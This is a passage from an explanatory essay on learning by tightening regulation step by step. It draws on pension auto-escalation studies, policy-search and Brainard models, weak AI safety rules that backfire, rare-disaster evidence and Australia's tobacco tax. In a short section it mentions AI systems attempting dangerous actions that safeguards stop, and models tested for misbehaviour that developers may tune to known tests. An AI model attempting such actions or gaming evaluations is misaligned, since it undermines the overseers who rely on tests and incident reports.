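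People learn much more from the experiment about the cost of saving than about its benefit. A rider who tries a helmet soon knows most of what there is to know about wearing one, but a saver feels the smaller pay packet at once and will not find out for thirty years what the savings are worth. People in their early thirties may also have small children and a new mortgage, so what they can afford then may be a poor guide to what they can afford at 50. Present bias could affect the final choice too, if the new rate applied to the next pay packet. Asking people to choose a year ahead would help, because the whole cost would then be in the future.

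For coercive versions, Levmore suggests requiring a three-fifths vote instead of a simple majority. A bare majority could force the other half to save more than they want, perhaps mainly to avoid having to support them in old age. At three-fifths there are three supporters for every two opponents, so the rule does more good than harm as long as the average opponent loses less than one and a half times what the average supporter gains. Counting votes also gives scattered savers as much weight as an organised industry, though it ignores how strongly each person feels. The three-fifths requirement makes most sense for tightening alone, because if repeal needed it too, just over 40 percent of voters could preserve a rule that everyone else wanted to drop.

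### What happened when savings rates rose automatically

No country has run Levmore's experiment, but many employers have raised their workers' pension contributions in steps. The best-known scheme is Save More Tomorrow, whose results the economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi published in 2004. Employees agreed in advance to put part of each future pay rise into their retirement accounts. Because the increases came with pay rises, their take-home pay did not have to fall. In the first company, 78 percent of those offered the plan joined, and 80 percent of them were still in it after the fourth pay rise. Their average saving rate rose from 3.5 to 13.6 percent of pay in 40 months.

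Those employees had volunteered, so their enthusiasm might not be typical. Employers later made such increases the default, a practice known as automatic escalation. Early evidence suggested that about 85 percent of employees accepted it, compared with about 25 percent when they had to sign up. According to the IRS, the American tax authority, the law now requires most new workplace plans to start employees at 3 percent of pay or more and raise that rate by one percentage point a year until it reaches at least 10 percent, unless the employee opts out.

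The long-run gains look much smaller. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine American companies that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation or both between 2005 and 2011. In each company they compared employees hired in the year before the change with those hired in the year after it, about 118,000 people in all. They then calculated the constant saving rate that would have produced the same retirement money, after counting job changes and withdrawals. The table compares the result with the gain projected from the first year alone, assuming 85 percent of employees accepted escalation.

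| Policy introduced | Companies | Gain projected from first year (% of income) | Gain after full accounting (% of income) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic enrolment | 4 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Automatic escalation, added to existing enrolment | 2 | about 2 | 0.2 |
| Both together | 3 | about 3.5 | 0.8 |

Part of the shortfall arose because people who were not subject to the policy also raised their contributions over time, and most of the increases under escalation would have happened anyway. Another part came from refusals. In a wider group of 21 plans, only 43 percent of employees accepted the first increase, 36 percent the second and 29 percent the third. Many employees also left before their employer's contributions fully belonged to them, and a new job put them back on the lowest step. Employees who left cashed out 42 percent of the money in their accounts.

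Only two companies added escalation by itself, so the figure of 0.2 percent is rough. In plans run by the investment company Vanguard, acceptance was about 60 percent. When Choi and colleagues assumed that rate, and that none of the extra increases would have happened anyway, the gain from escalation rose to 0.9 percent, still less than half of the first-year projection. An employer who judged the policy after a year would have greatly overestimated its effect, even with accurate records.

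Levmore's design would avoid some of these losses. Choi and colleagues suggest tying the saving rate to age, as his schedule does, instead of time in the job, so that a new job would not send people back to the starting rate. They also suggest making it harder to withdraw savings from earlier jobs.

Neither change would stop people from borrowing. Britain made automatic enrolment compulsory for employers and gave firms with 2 to 29 workers starting dates based on the last two digits of their payroll tax number. Those digits are effectively random, so *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?* (Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues, 2024) could compare employees who started earlier with similar employees who started later. Each extra month added £32 to £38 to the average employee's pension and £7 to unsecured debt such as overdrafts and personal loans. The new debt therefore equalled about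 a fifth of the pension gain, although loan defaults fell and credit scores rose slightly.

Britain then raised the minimum contribution from 2 percent of qualifying earnings to 5 percent in 2018 and 8 percent in 2019, a policy close to stepwise tightening. Choukhmane and Palmer (2025), in *The Effect of Increasing Retirement Saving on Consumption, Balance Sheets, and Welfare*, found that people paid for only a third of the increase by spending less. An earlier version, *How Do Consumers Finance Increased Retirement Savings?*, reported that the rest came from lower bank balances and more credit card debt. A regulator who looked only at pension accounts would have judged each step a success and missed most of what savers did in response.

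### What staying in a scheme reveals

Levmore's argument would treat a rise in opt-outs as a sign that a step was too high. In Britain, opt-outs did not rise significantly as the minimum contribution went from 2 to 8 percent, which looks like approval. But an employee who opted out also lost the employer's contribution, which rose from 1 to 3 percent of pay over the same period, so, as Choi and colleagues point out, leaving became more expensive with every step. The steady opt-out rate might mean that people were happy with 8 percent, or only that they did not want to give up the employer's money.

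Inertia weakens the signal further. In *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, Beshears, Guo and colleagues studied a British company whose default was almost certainly wrong for most of its staff. The employer added nothing to the first 12 percent of pay that a worker saved and matched only the next 6 percent, so saving exactly 12 percent was rarely sensible. After a year, three-quarters of employees had left the default, a larger share than in most plans with lower defaults. But those who stayed earned about a third less than their contribution rate would have predicted, most likely because lower-paid workers found it harder to make an active choice. Some of the people who did not object were therefore those whom the 12 percent rate was hurting most.

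A well-accepted series of steps may not settle how much people should save. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Automatic enrolment*, participation in workplace pensions among eligible British private-sector employees rose from just over 40 percent in 2012 to 89 percent in 2024. Yet a government-appointed commission reported in 2026 that 15 million people of working age were still saving too little, judged by how much of their earnings a pension would replace. The steps showed that most people would accept contributions of 8 percent, but whether that is enough depends on retirements that have mostly not begun.

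Surveys may also show how people would respond to each step without imposing it on them. Carranza, Choukhmane and colleagues (2026), in *Improving 401(k) Matches Using Hypothetical Choices*, asked people how much they would save under various rules for employer contributions, and found that the answers accurately predicted choices in real pension records. Unlike a factory facing a new emission limit, people answering such a survey have little reason to mislead. But their answers only show what they would do, and someone with present bias may save less than they later wish they had.

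## What each step can reveal, and when it misleads

In the worked example, one step would be enough to find the best level. At a strictness of 1 the rule yields 1.5 if *b* is 2 and 7.5 if *b* is 8, so a regulator that could measure the result would know *b*, and from that the best level. This works only because the regulator already knows the shape of the curve, whereas real regulators see the results at the levels they have tried and have to guess about the rest.

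### Searching along an unknown path

Callander (2008), in *Searching for Good Policies*, modelled a community that searches for a good policy in this way. In each period, two candidates compete in an election, the winner carries out the promised policy, and everyone sees the outcome. Both candidates propose what the median voter currently wants, so the search proceeds as if one person were in charge. For a safety rule, that person can be a regulator choosing how strict to be.

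In Callander's model, the link from policy to outcome is a Brownian motion, the jagged random line that economists use to describe share prices, except that it varies with policy instead of time. Everybody knows the line's average slope and how much it wobbles, but nobody knows the outcome of a particular policy until somebody tries it. Similar policies therefore tend to have similar outcomes, and the regulator is less certain about policies further from those it has tried. Tightening can also make things worse over some range even if it helps on average.

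The outcome measures how far society is from the balance it wants. A positive number means too much harm remains, a negative number means the rule prevents too much worthwhile activity, and zero is ideal. The loss is the square of the outcome. In Callander's simulations, one unit of policy change lowers the outcome by 1 on average, with a variance of 4, so the actual change typically differs from that average by about 2.

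Suppose that there is no rule yet and the outcome is 10. If the regulator tightens by *d* units, its expected loss is

(10 − d)² + 4d

The first term is the square of the distance the regulator expects to remain, and the second is the uncertainty, which grows with the size of the step. The sum is lowest at *d* = 8, where it is 36, compared with 100 for doing nothing. The regulator aims for an outcome of 2 instead of 0 because the last two units would add more to the second term than they would take off the first. The table shows one path the line might take.

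| | Strictness | Expected outcome | Actual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | – | 10 |
| First step | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Second step | 11 | 2 | −3 |
| Third step | just under 10 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

The first step improves the outcome greatly, but only to 5 instead of the expected 2. Using the same calculation, the regulator then tightens by three more units, which overshoots and brings the outcome to −3.

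The line has no gaps, so if it is at 5 when strictness is 8 and at −3 when strictness is 11, it must cross zero somewhere in between. The regulator now loosens the rule to just under 10, where it expects an outcome close to zero. It is also less uncertain than before because it knows the outcome on both sides. The outcome is 0.5, and the regulator stops there. Some level between this one and 11 must give exactly zero, but any further trial has a higher expected loss than staying put.

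At the start, the regulator would have settled for any outcome within 2 of the ideal. By the end, it accepts only an outcome within about 0.6, because it now has a narrow range to search. Callander proves that every search of this kind eventually stops, and that it almost never stops at the ideal. The steps in the example shrink from 8 to 3 to about 1. Callander contrasts this pattern with the political scientist Charles Lindblom's advice to make only small changes. Small steps are best once the regulator has bracketed the ideal, but a regulator who is far from it should begin with a large one.

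### Giving up too soon

Now suppose the search starts at an outcome of 3. The regulator tightens by one unit, expecting 2, but the outcome rises to 4. Tightening by two more units would bring the expected outcome down to 2, but the result is so uncertain that the expected loss is 12. Returning to the starting level gives a certain loss of 9, so the regulator goes back. It then stays there for good, because repeating a policy it has already tried gives no new information. From this starting point, the first step has about a 27 percent chance of going badly enough to end the search this way.

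Callander calls this getting stuck. It happens without lobbyists, corruption or differences in what people know. In the simulations, which ran 10,000 searches from each of ten starting points, about 17 to 50 percent of searches got stuck. They ended quickly, after an average of 1.5 to 4.1 policy changes. A worse starting position could lead to a better final result. The average final loss was much lower when the starting outcome was 10 instead of 5, because mildly dissatisfied voters give up more easily.

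A bad result can therefore justify either tightening further or retreating. Callander describes a debate between people who respond to every failed policy with a larger dose and people who want to reverse it at once. The economist Paul Krugman mocked the second group with the story of a driver who hits a pedestrian and then backs up over him to undo the damage. In the first example, the regulator expected 2 and got 5, but it was right to tighten further because 5 was much better than its starting point of 10. In the second, it expected 2 and got 4, and it was right to retreat because 4 was worse than its starting point of 3.

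The voters in the model care only about the present, so they give up quickly. Wong (2025), in *Forward-looking experimentation of correlated alternatives*, studied a patient decision-maker on a similar random line, where more is always better and there is no target to overshoot. The best strategy there is to keep exploring until the current option is sufficiently worse than the best known one, then return to that one. A more patient decision-maker should tolerate a larger drop. Patience therefore makes getting stuck less likely, but Callander notes that it can still happen if people discount the future at all.

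Not knowing the average slope, meaning how much tightening usually helps, makes matters worse. A regulator in this position should take a smaller first step. If the result is bad, it may conclude that tightening does less than it thought and give up sooner. Regulators of a new technology probably face this problem. There is little evidence for the model, though *Searching and Learning by Trial and Error* (Callander, 2011) applied the same approach to new products and reproduced some features of the product life cycle.

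### The power to come back

In both examples the regulator eventually loosened the rule. If it could only tighten, the first search would end at a strictness of 11 with a loss of 9, instead of just under 10 with a loss of 0.25. In the second search, the regulator could not go back from 4 to 3. Staying at 4 would bring a certain loss of 16, and tightening again would bring an expected loss of 12, so it would tighten after bad news, which it would not do if it could loosen.

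A trial is also worth more if the regulator can reverse it. In *Learning Through Policy Variation*, Listokin (2008) compares an existing policy worth 50 dollars a period with a new one that costs 20 and brings either 120 or nothing. Suppose the two results are equally likely and the cost recurs. The new policy is then worth 40 on average, so a regulator that looked only one period ahead would reject it. Over two periods, the old policy yields 100. Trying the new policy first yields 115 on average if the regulator can keep it after a success and return to the old one after a failure. If the regulator cannot go back, the new policy yields 80 on average.

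Listokin concludes that lawmakers should prefer the more uncertain of two otherwise equal policies if both are reversible, but that uncertainty counts against a policy that is irreversible. Listokin quotes the eighteenth-century statesman Edmund Burke, who advised reformers to move slowly so that the success or failure of one step "gives light to us in the second". The usual argument for stepwise tightening is similar, but Listokin thinks such caution is best when changes are hard to undo. A regulator that wants to learn by tightening should therefore make sure, before the first step, that it can loosen the rule later.

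### Using less than the best guess

In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, Brainard (1967) gave the classic argument for moving cautiously. If policymakers are unsure how strongly a tool works, they should use less of it than their best guess implies.

Suppose that a regulator wants to reduce a harm by 10 units. Its best estimate is that each unit of strictness reduces the harm by 2, with a standard error of 1. Acting on the best guess means a strictness of 5. But if the true effect is 1 or 3, a strictness of 5 reduces the harm by 5 or 15, so the regulator misses by 5 either way. A strictness of 4 would miss by 6 in the first case but by only 2 in the second. The expected loss at strictness *s* is

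(10 − 2s)² + s²

The second term is the uncertainty, which grows with the square of the strictness. The best choice is 4, which lowers the expected loss from 25 to 20. With a standard error of 2, the best choice falls to 2.5. Callander's regulator tightened by 8 units instead of 10 for the same reason.

Caution matters most when the estimated effect is small. If the estimate were 0.1, acting on the best guess would mean a strictness of 100, while following Brainard's rule would mean about 1. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026), in *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, calculate that when a tool's true effect equals the standard error, acting on the best guess is worse than doing nothing about 31 percent of the time.

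Montiel Olea and colleagues also study policies with several goals, such as a single tax on groups that respond differently. A policymaker who cared only about the worst case would leave the tax where it is, because a change might help with one group exactly as much as it hurts with another. They nevertheless recommend Brainard's rule. With one tool, its expected loss is at worst about 10 percent higher than if the policymaker did nothing, and it can do far better when the evidence is good.

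The argument has also influenced thinking about central banks. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends it from one decision to many and finds that gradual adjustment is optimal. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* describes staff research on whether this kind of uncertainty should lead central banks to adjust interest rates more slowly. Montiel Olea and colleagues applied the rule to monetary policy and found that the resulting changes were noticeably smaller than those based on the best guess, but often still decisive.

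The result supports caution only when the uncertainty is about how well the tool works. Independent uncertainty about how large the problem is does not change the best choice. Like the worked example, the rule also treats doing too much and doing too little as equally bad. Following it keeps a regulator close to the current policy, whatever that is, so for a new technology with hardly any rules it means staying close to no regulation.

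Brainard's rule also does not protect a regulator from biased evidence. Montiel Olea and colleagues find that policymakers should prefer a noisy but unbiased estimate to a precise one that is moderately biased. Policy trials are often biased. China has tested many policies in selected places before adopting them nationally, and the Becker Friedman Institute's *Policy Experimentation in China* reports that those places were substantially more developed than average. Local politicians also put extra effort and money into the trials that nobody could repeat nationwide, and the central government did not fully allow for either problem when it judged the results. A regulator that tightens rules on a few willing companies first may be misled in the same way.

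### When a weak rule is worse than none

Brainard's argument assumes that a requirement half as strong has half the effect. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a model of two companies to show that a weak requirement can have the opposite effect from a strong one. The developer builds a general-purpose AI model, and the specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as health care or legal work. The EU's AI Act and Colorado's AI law also distinguish between these two roles.

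The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The developer then decides how much to invest in the model's performance and safety. The specialist adds to both and sells the product, and the two companies share the revenue. Safety and performance are each a single number that rises with investment. Customers pay for both, so the companies would invest in some safety even without a rule.

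In the simplest example, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which the companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no rule, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety level is 0.5. If the regulator then requires the specialist, but not the developer, to bring the product up to at least 0.4, the level falls to 0.4, even though the product already exceeded that minimum. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 however little the developer contributes. If the developer contributes 0.25 as before, it earns 0.25 from its share of the revenue and spends 0.0625, which leaves 0.1875. If it contributes nothing, it earns 0.2 and spends nothing. It therefore stops investing in safety, and the specialist raises the level only to the required minimum.

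| Minimum for the specialist | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1, with a minimum of 0.5 for the developer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Every minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than no rule would. The rule in the last row doubles the level of safety and raises each company's profit by about a sixth. Without a rule, each company pays the full cost of the safety it adds but gets only half of the revenue, so both invest too little. They could promise each other to invest more, but the developer knows that the specialist, which moves last, would gain by breaking its promise. A minimum for both companies makes the promise credible.

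Laufer and colleagues prove that the harmful range exists for all cost functions of this type, as long as both companies would invest in both safety and performance without a rule. In their model, a minimum placed on the developer alone never backfires. They leave out competition between developers and between specialists. They also assume that safety only accumulates, although they note that adapting an AI model can sometimes damage its safeguards. They show that a weak rule can reduce safety, but do not claim to have found a law that has done so.

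In this example, a regulator who raises the specialist's minimum from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3 sees no effect, and at 0.4 safety falls by a fifth. The regulator might reasonably conclude that such rules are useless or harmful and repeal them, even though a minimum of 0.6 would have made safety higher than it was with no rule. If it never measured safety before the rule, it might instead mistake full compliance for success and stop at 0.4.

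The regulator could skip the harmful range by making the first step 0.6, but it would need to know roughly where the range lies. It is safer to require the developer to keep contributing the 0.25 that it already does, which costs the developer nothing extra and keeps the final level from falling below 0.5. The regulator should look at what each company spends on safety as well as at the finished product. If the developer's spending collapses as the specialist's rises, the rule is in the wrong place, but that is no reason to abandon regulation.

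### Ten quiet years

The regulator could see the outcome of each step in the cases so far, but for the worst harms there may be no outcome to observe. Suppose a disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, and a new rule might cut this to 1 percent or might do nothing. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 82 percent (0.98^10) if the rule does nothing and about 90 percent (0.99^10) if it works. The regulator should therefore expect a decade without a disaster in either case.

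If a regulator starts out thinking the rule is equally likely to work or do nothing, ten quiet years should raise its estimate of the chance that the rule works from 50 to 52.5 percent. To become 95 percent sure on this evidence alone, the regulator would need about 290 quiet years. Changing the rule every year makes the problem worse, because the regulator has only one year of evidence about each level.

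Quiet years are weak evidence about whether the rule works, though supporters will say they prove its success and opponents will say they prove there was never any danger. A disaster is stronger evidence, since it is twice as likely if the rule does nothing as it is if the rule works. One disaster in a single year should lower the regulator's confidence that the rule works from 50 to 33 percent, which cancels out the evidence from about 68 quiet years. But even a rule that works has an almost 10 percent chance of at least one disaster in a decade, so a public that judges the rule by a single event may well get it wrong.

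It is hard to tell whether a stricter rule has reduced the risk, as much because there are few cases as because the odds of an accident are low. If a hundred separate factories each had a 2 percent risk of an accident per year, there would be about twenty accidents in ten years. A rule that halved the risk would reduce that to about ten, and the regulator would probably notice. But Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten US companies at the AI frontier, and for a disaster that affects a whole country, there is only one case to observe at a time.

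A regulator that starts with a mild rule and waits for better evidence before tightening it is assuming that it will still be able to. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, argues that people can learn most of a new technology's effects on society only by using it. As they use it, the industry grows and gains political influence. By the time a regulator knows which rule it needs, the industry may be strong enough to block that rule.

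### Near misses, tests and incident reports

A regulator can learn more by counting events that are more frequent than disasters. Suppose there are a hundred near misses for every disaster, such as an AI system attempting something dangerous that a safeguard stops. If a rule is meant to cut the yearly risk of disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent, the regulator would expect about twenty near misses over ten years if the rule failed and about ten if it worked. Judging the rule a success if there were fewer than fifteen would give the right answer about 90 percent of the time. Judging it by whether a disaster had happened would give the right answer about 54 percent of the time.

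Near misses help a regulator judge the risk of disaster only if they have the same causes as disasters. A rule that stops misuse by amateurs might halve the number of near misses without affecting skilled attackers, who are the ones likely to succeed. The regulator could then mistake the drop for a similar fall in the risk of disaster. It can partly guard against this by recording how far each incident got and which safeguard stopped it. An attempt that got past four of five safeguards is better evidence about the chance of a disaster than one that failed at the first.

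Tests produce evidence faster because nobody has to wait for an accident. In one day, a laboratory can run an AI model a thousand times through a situation designed to provoke misbehavior. If the model misbehaves in 2 percent of the runs before a new safeguard is added and 1 percent after, the laboratory will see the difference almost at once. It can also test safeguards stricter than the law requires, so the regulator learns about the next step before imposing it. Test periods before release use this approach.

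But a test result may not hold in real use. A developer that knows which tests matter will work hardest on those, much as Chinese officials put extra effort into trials. The model may also face situations that no tester imagined, which is why Callander thinks learning in the laboratory has limits. A regulator can reduce the first problem by keeping some tests secret and changing them often, but it still needs reports from actual use to address the second.

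Those reports must come mostly from the companies, which have reasons to keep quiet. Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, studied a regulator that must decide whether to approve an innovation when only the firms developing it know its effects. They found that competition between the firms makes it harder for the regulator to get that information. A legal duty to report incidents helps, but it also changes the number of reports. Suppose a rule cuts near misses from twenty to ten while a new reporting duty raises the share that companies report from 40 to 90 percent. The regulator receives eight reports before the change and nine after, so the rule appears to have achieved nothing even though it halved the number of near misses.

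The simplest solution is to introduce the reporting duty first, with clear definitions, and keep it unchanged for a while before tightening anything else. This gives the regulator a baseline for comparing the later steps. The regulator should also avoid punishing companies just for reporting many incidents, since the most careful company may well report the most.

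## Why rules are hard to loosen

A regulator that learns the right level by tightening a rule will sometimes go too far and need to loosen it. Officials usually have the legal power to do this, but whether they use it depends on who wants the rule changed, and each step of tightening can change who that is.

### How each step recruits supporters for the next

Four years before the essay on helmets and savings, Levmore took a much more negative view of gradual change. In *Interest groups and the problem with incrementalism* (2010), he calls a proposal incrementalist if people who want something more drastic support it partly because it may lead there. For example, a smoking ban in restaurants is incrementalist if its backers hope to end smoking in all public places.

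Suppose a town bans smoking in restaurants but not in bars. The restaurant owners fought the ban and lost, and some of their customers now go to bars, where they can still smoke. The owners would prefer no ban at all, but their second choice is a ban that covers bars too. When campaigners propose one, the restaurants have a reason to support it. Levmore uses the term "incrementalism problem" for this pattern, in which a group that loses one fight then helps to regulate its competitors.

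An invented example shows how this can decide the result. The campaigners have 12 units of political influence in any one fight, the restaurants 10 and the bars 14. A ban covering both trades fails, by 12 to 24. A ban covering only restaurants passes, by 12 to 10, if the bars stay out, as they may well do if they expect to gain customers. Without help, the campaigners would then lose to the bars by 12 to 14, but with the restaurants on their side they win by 22 to 14. The town ends up with the full ban it would have rejected at the start, whether or not banning smoking in bars does more good than harm.

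In the example, support rises from 12 to 22 after the first ban, even though nobody has learned anything about smoking. This complicates Levmore's later argument that lawmakers can learn from the reaction to each step.

Something similar seems to have happened in Massachusetts. According to Reason's *Divide and Conquer*, the state's trade group for restaurants and bars stopped opposing a statewide smoking ban after seventy towns and cities, including Boston, had banned smoking in those businesses. Its president pointed to the number of restaurants already in those communities. The group stayed neutral rather than supporting the ban, probably because its members in other towns still stood to lose from it.

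Levmore thinks the problem is most striking when people cannot cheaply undo what they did to comply. Restaurants can put the ashtrays back if the town repeals its smoking ban, so they might still join the bars in fighting for repeal. But suppose a law requires wheelchair ramps, first in new buildings and then in existing commercial ones. An owner who has already built a ramp gains almost nothing from repeal, but gains if competitors have to pay for ramps too. Small shops, which the law does not yet cover, are unsure which side to take, because the law raises their competitors' costs but may reach them next.

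The problem is milder when lawmakers actually learn from each step. If restaurants lose hardly any customers after the first ban, bars have less to fear from a second ban, and lawmakers have a better reason to pass it. In 2010, however, Levmore considered such learning a rather weak defence of small steps.

### Paying the losers, or announcing the last step

One remedy is to compensate the losers. The advocates aim to divide their opponents and defeat them one at a time, and Levmore suggests that compensation could encourage the opponents to form a coalition instead.

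He says this would be difficult because somebody has to decide which laws call for payment, and almost any law can be described as one step in a longer series. Groups hoping for payment would also lobby more, and much of that lobbying would be wasteful.

Levmore's other remedy is to make advocates disclose their final aim at the outset, and then to forbid regulation beyond a stated limit for some time. Bars would know from the beginning whether they were next, and could decide whether to fight alongside the restaurants. Levmore only sketches this idea and concedes that the problem is clearer than the solution. But a later legislature can usually break the promise, and a regulator that tightens rules in order to learn doesn't know its final aim.

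Such a regulator could still announce a ceiling. In the worked example, it might promise not to go above 4 without a new law, because 4 is the strictest level that cannot do net harm. The promise would reassure opponents, but keeping it would mean giving up a quarter of the possible net benefit if *b* turned out to be 8.

A law that expires on a fixed date protects opponents in a different way, because its supporters must win again to keep it. Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2014), in *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law*, discuss a temporary smoking ban in Champaign, Illinois. They write that the advantages of temporary laws include the information they provide, and that the disadvantages include lower-quality law and the expense of switching both when the law begins and when it ends. Temporary laws therefore suit smoking bans better than ramp requirements, because a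 bar can go back to its old ways when a ban expires, but a building owner cannot recover the cost of a ramp.

### Accidents and quiet years

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks the way people react to accidents also makes rules hard to loosen. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, politicians called for stricter drilling rules. In *Regulation Ratchet*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked when anybody had last called for weaker rules because an industry, such as hairdressing, had gone a long time without a disaster.

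Accidents happen sooner or later in any activity. If officials tighten the rules after each accident and never loosen them in between, the rules can only become stricter. Hanson argues that people who accept this pattern might as well tighten the rules now, since the rules will become stricter anyway. People who would not loosen a rule however long the activity went without an accident apparently want the strictest rule possible, which probably means banning the activity.

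However, a regulator should react more to an accident than to a quiet year. In the earlier example, where the yearly risk was either 1 or 2 percent, one disaster outweighed about 68 quiet years. A regulator that tightens sharply after a disaster and barely moves for the next ten years may therefore be reading the evidence correctly.

The bias that Hanson describes appears over longer periods. If a regulator starts out thinking that the yearly chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 1 or 2 percent, and the true figure is 1 percent, a century will have on average one disaster and 99 quiet years. That record should lower the regulator's confidence in the 2 percent figure from 50 to about 42 percent, but a regulator that ignores quiet years would end the century 67 percent confident in it.

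The health economist Austin Frakt replied in *Does Regulation Always Tighten?*, on the blog The Incidental Economist, that Hanson's argument is true in logic but false in reality. Special interests weaken rules, which economists call regulatory capture, and some administrations enforce rules less than others. New technology also weakens rules that stay the same, since they may no longer apply to what companies do. Hanson answered in an update to his post that he had never denied such influences, and that he was describing one factor among many, which others could cancel out.

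In *The Regulation Ratchet, Revisited*, Frakt argued that even this factor can loosen rules as well as tighten them. After a long period without a serious banking crisis, people in the United States saw less need for tight rules, and this helped bring about the repeal of the Glass-Steagall Act, which had separated commercial from investment banking. Frakt also quoted a reader with long experience in medicine, who said that his specialty had dropped some monitoring requirements because techniques had become safer. Frakt conceded that rules may tighten more easily than they loosen.

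His examples show that rules do loosen, but only in the medical one did they clearly loosen for a good reason. American banking rules loosened during a long calm that ended in the 2008 crisis. If rules loosen in calm periods and tighten after disasters, they may be loosest just before they matter most. Lax enforcement also misleads regulators about what a requirement does. If they only half enforce a requirement of 4, it may work like a requirement of 2, and they will draw the wrong conclusion about 4.

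In *Why Excess Regulation* (2026), Hanson argues that firms find and adopt better practices much faster than governments do, yet governments influence firms far more than firms influence governments. People tend to condemn firms' influence on governments as corruption. Hanson thinks that suppressing this influence makes society adapt less well, whereas Frakt sees it as one way that good rules decay. Both could be right about different rules, so an industry's success in weakening a rule does not show whether the rule was too strict.

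### Rules that create a demand for more rules

Lee's argument for a one-way ratchet rests mainly on what people can see, rather than on accidents. The cost of a rule is usually spread over many people, and few of them trace it back to the rule. Those who do would each gain too little from repeal to organise a campaign. But the people who benefit have a stake in keeping the rule, as do the lawyers who help them claim and the businesses that supply them. Lee gives the example of grocers who lobby against cuts to food stamps. Regulators lose little if the rule fails, and can propose another to deal with the consequences.

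Lee's leading example begins with the wage caps of the Second World War. American employers could not attract workers with higher pay, so more of them offered health insurance, which the government excluded from employees' taxable income. A worker taxed at 20 percent saves 600 dollars in tax by receiving a 3,000-dollar policy instead of 3,000 dollars in wages. The tax advantage remained after the wage caps ended. Because workers lost this insurance when they retired, Lee argues, it strengthened the case for Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans.

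In this story one rule led to another, but the government did repeal the wage caps that started it. The tax advantage, which had millions of beneficiaries, proved hard to repeal. A regulator that wants to be able to reverse a step should therefore consider who would lose from the reversal. A requirement that nobody profits from is easier to withdraw than one that has created an industry of consultants and suppliers.

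In *Addictive Law* (2021), Levmore adds an explanation that doesn't depend on interest groups. People who can appeal to an authority gradually stop settling problems themselves, and so come to want more authority. He describes the Chicago apartment building where he lives, which has housed twenty families since 1917. Neighbours probably once relied on social convention to limit noise. After some wild teenage parties around 1970, the building's elected board made rules about parties in storage rooms. By 2000, anyone who bought an apartment had to accept rules on noise, pets, grilling and children's parties, and residents had got used to complaining to the board instead of to each other.

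Levmore calls this an addiction because people would have tried to prevent it if they had seen it coming. He compares it to smoking and suggests a similar remedy, rewarding people who deal with a problem privately. He admits that one building and one childhood are not solid evidence, and that people may be happier with rules than with confrontations. He also points out that repeals are a poor measure of whether law is shrinking, since repeal often replaces one set of rules with another. His observation that American agencies issue at least two thousand new regulations a year needs similar caution, because an exemption adds to that count while making the law looser.

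The deregulation of American airlines is the standard counterexample. From 1938 a federal board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Most airlines wanted to keep these rules, and on Lee's account organised beneficiaries like these block repeal. But Congress began to dismantle the system in 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984. One reason was that the cost of the rules was unusually easy to see, because airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside the board's control and charged much less for similar distances. Congress kept safety regulation in place under a separate agency. Lawmakers also loosened some AI laws in 2026.

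### Australia's tobacco tax

Few governments have raised a tax in steps for as long as Australia has raised its tobacco excise. The government increased it by 25 percent in 2010, by 12.5 percent a year from 2013 to 2020, and by 5 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, on top of regular adjustments for wage growth. The eight increases of 12.5 percent alone multiplied the rate by more than two and a half. By March 2026 the rate had reached A$1.53 a cigarette, or about A$30 for a pack of 20, with another increase scheduled for September, according to Tobacco Reporter's *NSW Premier Backs Review of Tobacco Excise Tax* (2026).

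For years the policy appeared to be working. In government household surveys, the share of people aged 14 and over who smoked daily fell from 15.1 percent in 2010 to 8.3 percent in 2022–23. Other measures, such as plain packaging from 2012, probably contributed. But revenue then began to fall much faster than smoking. The table combines figures from two articles in the trade magazine Tobacco Reporter, *Australia Trying to Define Extent of Illicit Tobacco Crisis* and *Australian Party Calls for 80% Tobacco Tax Cut* (2026).

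| Financial year | Tobacco excise revenue (A$ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 16.3 |
| 2022–23 | 12.6 |
| 2024–25 | 7.7 |
| 2025–26 (projected) | about 4 |
| 2029–30 (projected) | 2 |

Since the rate rose throughout, legal sales must have fallen even faster than revenue. Many smokers had switched to illegal cigarettes, which cost A$10 to A$20 a pack against more than A$50 for legal ones, according to Head Topics' *Federal data shows Australia's illicit tobacco market may be shrinking*. The national statistics bureau estimates that illicit products rose from 12 percent of nicotine consumption in 2017 to 80 percent in 2025, while total consumption grew by nearly 40 percent. These figures imply that legal consumption fell by about two-thirds and illicit consumption rose about ninefold.

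The 80 percent includes vapes, almost all of which people buy illegally because Australia restricts their sale. Estimates for tobacco alone are lower and vary widely. *The Illicit Tobacco Crisis in Australia*, by the Coalition Taskforce to Tackle Illegal Tobacco, lists several. The tax office put the illicit share at about 25 percent in 2023–24 and warned that this might be too low. The government's illicit tobacco commissioner put it at 50 to 60 percent in 2024–25, and the statistics bureau at 69 percent on a comparable basis. The taskforce belongs to the opposition and wants a lower tax, but the estimates are official.

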